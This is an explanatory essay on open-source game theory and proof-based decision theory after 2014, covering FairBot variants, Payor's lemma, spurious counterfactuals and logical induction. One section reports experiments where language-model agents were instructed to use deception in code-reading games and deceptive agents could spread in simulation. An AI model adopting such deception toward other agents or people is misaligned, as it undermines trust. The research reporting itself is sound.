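Later research only partly supports Kosoy's judgement of the proof-based work. Researchers kept some of its results, mainly those about cooperation between programs. They also continued to use the diagnosis of spurious proofs to test new decision theories, and they still specified an agent completely before arguing about what it would do.

### Cooperation between programs

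FairBot is now a standard example in open-source game theory, the study of games between agents that can read each other's source code. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, extended the subject to human institutions, since one company can read another's bylaws. Economists had mostly asked which programs the designers would choose in equilibrium. Critch and his co-authors thought this question was premature, because even experts find it hard to predict how two given programs will interact.

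One example is CUPOD(k), short for "cooperate unless proof of defection". It searches all proofs of up to k characters and defects only if one shows that its opponent will defect. Against DefectBot, CUPOD(10) cooperates because no such proof fits into ten characters. CUPOD(10^9) can search proofs up to about 200,000 pages long, so it finds a proof and defects.

CUPOD follows the rule Oesterheld discussed on AXRP, which is to cooperate unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Two copies therefore defect against each other once k, the limit on proof length, is large enough, so a designer who chose cooperation as the friendlier default would get the worse outcome.

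Another of their programs cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". This is easier to prove than FairBot's condition, that the opponent cooperates. The sentence would also be true if the program defected, but this doesn't allow spurious proofs, because a proof that the program defects would also prove the sentence and make the program cooperate. The chicken rule is therefore built in. The program cooperates with copies of itself and with FairBot. No opponent can exploit it, because whenever it cooperates, the sentence it has proved implies that its opponent does too.

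Some of the older theory is still unfinished. In 2022, Critch and colleagues did not know whether existing logic was enough to build a limited-search version of every modal agent.

### Cooperation without a proof search

In 2019, Oesterheld found a simple way to stop two programs from running each other forever. It needs a random number but no proofs:

```
GroundedFairBot(X):
    with probability ε: return C
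    otherwise:          return X(GroundedFairBot)
```

When two such programs meet, each simulation has a chance ε of stopping with "cooperate", and every program above it in the chain copies that answer, so both players cooperate. If ε is 1%, the chain is about 100 simulations long on average, which takes far less work than searching through all proofs.

The drawback is that the program sometimes cooperates with a defector. With the payoffs used earlier and ε at 1%, a program that always defects gets 3 once in a hundred games and 1 otherwise, an average of 1.02, compared with the 2 it would get by cooperating. Defecting scores higher than cooperating only if ε is above one half.

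A player who relies on simulation might still meet one who relies on proofs. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, showed that they cooperate. Let G be the claim that GroundedFairBot cooperates with FairBot:

1. If G has a proof, FairBot finds it and cooperates.
2. If FairBot cooperates, so does GroundedFairBot, whether it copies FairBot or cooperates at random.
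3. So if G has a proof, G is true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves G.

FairBot finds the proof and cooperates, and GroundedFairBot cooperates too. Löb's theorem therefore still helps predict the outcome even when one player never looks for a proof.

PrudentBot cooperates only with programs that defect against DefectBot, so it needs a small change to cooperate with GroundedFairBot, which cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. Oesterheld relaxes this requirement so that the opponent must defect against DefectBot with at least some set probability, which can be no higher than 1 − ε. With that change, FairBot, PrudentBot, GroundedFairBot and the program that proves "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates" all cooperate with one another. The old program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself cooperates with none of them.

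Oesterheld argued that simulation takes less computation than proof. Critch and colleagues reply that a verifier could be faster than a simulator if it first tried the hypotheses most likely to cut short the loop in which each program reasons about the other. That is a reason to design better proof searches, but the search in their definitions tries every string in alphabetical order.

### Payor's lemma

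A newer result makes cooperation by proof much easier to establish. Critch's *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* (2023) replaces Löb's theorem with a lemma by James Payor:

if PA ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then PA ⊢ x.

Let x be the claim that everyone in a group cooperates. In *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* (2023), Critch reads □x → x as "the group is trustworthy", meaning that if the group verifies that it will cooperate, it does cooperate. The lemma then says that a group will cooperate if it provably cooperates whenever it has verified its own trustworthiness. The whole proof is:

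1. x → (□x → x), because a true claim follows from anything.
2. □x → □(□x → x), from line 1, since PA can prove line 1 and apply it to a proof of x.
3. □(□x → x) → x, by assumption.
4. □x → x, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□x → x), because line 4 is now proved.
6. x, from lines 3 and 5.

The proof needs only two of the three facts about the box used for Löb's theorem, and no specially constructed self-referential sentence. Critch says the argument for group cooperation takes about 6 lines, compared with about 18 if it starts by proving Löb's theorem.

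In his version for three agents, the agents may use different axioms, as long as each set extends PA. Each agent cooperates if it can prove the following: if all three agents can prove that everyone cooperates, then everyone does. Together, the three rules give the assumption in line 3, so everyone cooperates.

Payor also disliked the argument from Löb's theorem as a model of good reasoning, because he wanted an agent to see how its choice affects its opponent and then choose to cooperate. His two-player agent, Alice, cooperates when she can prove that, if her cooperation is provable, Bob will cooperate. Bob can't exploit her. If Alice cooperates, she has found her proof, so PA can prove that she cooperates. This fact and her proof together imply that Bob cooperates too.

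A reader saw a possible flaw in the group version. The statement "If our cooperation is provable, we cooperate" is also true if the cooperation is not provable, so an agent that proved the group's cooperation unprovable would cooperate, which seems self-destructive. Payor answered that no agent can find such a proof, because PA cannot prove that a sentence has no proof. He suggested that the construction works perhaps because "two different weirdnesses are canceling each other out".

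That answer depends on an unlimited search. A practical version needs more care because PA can prove that a sentence has no proof up to a given length. In the discussion, Critch conjectured a bounded lemma but had not written out the calculations, and Payor only sketched a bounded agent.

For agents that use proofs, Payor's lemma mainly simplifies the argument. Demski points out in *Comparing Payor & Löb* (2025) that □(□x → x) is equivalent to □x in provability logic, so trusting one's belief in x is the same as believing x. Armstrong had observed that this equivalence fails with probabilities.

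Cooperation based on Löb's theorem is fragile. For example, FairBot and WaitFairBot fail to cooperate only because one uses stronger axioms than the other. Demski thinks such a difference shouldn't matter much to agents that are confident in both sets of axioms. He hopes Payor's lemma will carry over to probabilities more easily than Löb's theorem.

The evidence for this is still weak. In *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* (2023), Demski conjectured that some form of the lemma holds for many theories of self-referential probability, but called his theorem "only very limited evidence". *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* (2023) argues that it holds in one such theory, although its author later called the framing "somewhat confused".

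Even a probabilistic lemma would not be a decision theory, because Critch's agents have to be told in advance which outcome counts as cooperation, and a general method would have to find a good outcome itself. By November 2025, Demski had not found such a method. A commenter on his post wrote that acting on a belief in x is sensible only if x is good. An agent that does so when x is bad is a fatalist, like the two CUPODs that defect because they can prove they will.

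### Programs written by language models

Until recently, people had to write the programs for these games by hand. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models write them. They first tested whether models could understand such programs, using 239 strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The model had to predict from the source code whether a strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with the programs' names hidden, and 84% after every name in the code was scrambled.

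Pairs of agents, all running the model Kimi K2, then wrote programs to play each other. After each match, each agent could see its opponent's code and write a new program. Some agents were told only to maximise their payoff, while others were also told either to avoid deception or to use it where it helped.

The programs analysed their opponents' code most in the first match and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they settled on simple rules similar to tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move. In a simulation where the more successful types of agent spread, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could take over, depending on the starting mix. In a second game, where players collected coins on a grid, the plain payoff maximisers always won.

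These experiments use the setting of the 2014 work but not its method, since Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner did no formal verification. They also provide little evidence about FairBot's original problem, because FairBot secures cooperation in a single round, while a player in a repeated game can reward cooperation and punish defection without reading any code.

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) repeats the proof that two FairBots cooperate, and adds that neither player gains by switching to another program. It then replaces the proof search with a language model, which reads the opponent's program and writes a reply. After test runs, the method revises the model's instructions using error messages and scores.

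The experiments do not include the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the three simplest games, both players always receive the same payoff, so neither has a reason to exploit the other. In one of these games, each player gets 11 if both pick the first action, but each loses 30 if one picks the first and the other picks the second. The method soon found the best outcome in all three games.

The final programs printed for the game with payoffs of 11 and −30 both pick the first action every time. One contains the comment "I am committing to cooperation. Please match me." Neither program reads the other's code while running, because the language model had already read it. In a harder task, where two players had to collect food together on a grid, results varied widely and got worse in the later stages. FairBot appears here as a proof that cooperation is possible, but the working system takes little from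 its design.

### The five-and-ten problem as a test

Researchers now often call the fault behind spurious proofs a spurious counterfactual, a term that also covers agents that don't use proofs. An agent has a spurious counterfactual if it rates an action poorly only because it never takes that action.

The five-and-ten problem tests how an agent that knows its own code evaluates its options. Taking $10 is obviously better than taking $5, so if the agent takes the $5, the fault must be in how it evaluates them. Garrabrant used the problem to test logical inductors in 2017. Troll Bridge is a harder test for agents that pass it.

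People have continued to propose solutions. One person devised a rule to block spurious proofs, then learned that it was the same as the chicken rule. The proposal did add a bound on proof length. Any proof in PA that the agent refuses an action must be at least as long as the shortest proof of that action's payoff.

This guarantee assumes that every action has a provable payoff. It also doesn't cover cases like Eisenstat's counterexample, where the misleading implication doesn't depend on a proof that the agent refuses the action.

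Another proposal is to evaluate an action by setting the agent's output to that action and working out what follows, without asking why the agent would choose it. This gives the right answer in the five-and-ten problem. A critic objected that it is essentially causal decision theory, so it may fail on the problems that proof-based agents were designed to solve, such as the twin Prisoner's Dilemma. The proposer replied that the aim was only to handle very simple decisions by agents that reason about themselves. A solution to the five-and-ten problem must therefore also keep the advantages that made proof-based agents attractive.

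A 2026 research plan questions the test itself, suggesting that an inductor-based agent that takes the $5 forever should perhaps be described as preferring the $5. The stated payoffs would then be the wrong description of what the agent wants, and a different order of traders would give it different preferences. This may be a useful way to describe an existing agent, but a designer who wants an agent that takes the $10 still has to know which order of traders will produce one.

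### Specifying the agent completely

The proof-based researchers' habit that transferred most easily to other work was specifying the world, the agent and the agent's reasoning so fully that the agent's choice became a theorem. If an argument relies on what an agent "would expect" without defining that expectation, two people can disagree about the agent's choice and have no way to settle it. A full specification also exposes hidden assumptions, such as the assumption that a decision problem is fair.

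Critch and colleagues print their agents as short Python programs and ask readers to predict the outcome of each game before reading on. The surprise about the two CUPODs depends on this precision. If the agents were described loosely, a reader who expected them to cooperate could blame the description.

The discussion of Payor's lemma shows how the habit helps people find mistakes. Critch suggested combining three agents' axioms into one system, whose single axiom would be that all of one agent's axioms are true, or all of another's, or all of the third's. A reader noticed that PA has infinitely many axioms, so this axiom would be infinitely long, and proposed using many finite sentences instead, one for each choice of a finite set of axioms from each agent. Someone else objected that this made the system too strong, then checked a specific case and withdrew the objection. The discussion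 also made clear that the theorem does not need a combined system.

### New work on logical induction

Logical induction replaced proof search as the starting point for much of the later theory. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer's 2023 theory of bounded inductive rationality applies a similar idea directly to choices. It replaces logical induction's traders, which bet on sentences, with hypotheses that each pair a recommended option with a promised reward.

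Suppose the agent repeatedly faces the earlier $10 bet on a distant digit of π, with a new digit each time. Two hypotheses recommend betting, but one predicts winnings of $10 and the other $9. The agent learns to follow the second because its prediction is correct on average, while the first keeps overestimating the winnings. The agent must keep testing every hypothesis that a program can compute efficiently, but it never has to assign a probability to a digit. This provides the rule for choosing actions that logical induction lacks. The guarantees again concern the long run, so they don't protect an agent from a single disastrous test.

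The 2026 plan instead uses logical induction to describe how intelligent agents think, not to prescribe how they should choose. Part of the plan is to define an action as a kind of belief. Suppose a predictor is connected to a robot arm that moves whenever the predictor expects it to. The predictor will learn that some of its beliefs come true because it holds them, and these beliefs are its actions. A goal is then an outcome that the predictor considers likely and that depends on those beliefs.

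The definition is too broad because it also covers other self-fulfilling beliefs. A trusted forecaster who predicts a bank run may cause one, but the run is not the forecaster's action in the ordinary sense. Another problem arises if having a choice means being uncertain about what one will do. An inductor's beliefs settle over time, so it would gradually lose its ability to choose as its reasoning improved.

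The other part of the plan studies how the order of traders shapes an agent's lasting preferences. A problem for this work is that the logical induction criterion is very demanding. For example, an inductor must eventually predict the nth binary digit of π on day n, even though a sensible reasoner without time to calculate the digit would assign 50% to each possible value. One suggestion is to require only that no simple trader can exploit the market, which might make the theory easier to approximate.

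### What researchers dropped

Oesterheld asks whether programs built on different principles will cooperate when they meet, and finds that the four he studied do. For designers who cannot agree on one program in advance, this question is more practical than the search for a single best modal agent. TrollBot had already made that search look unpromising, and none of this work continues it.
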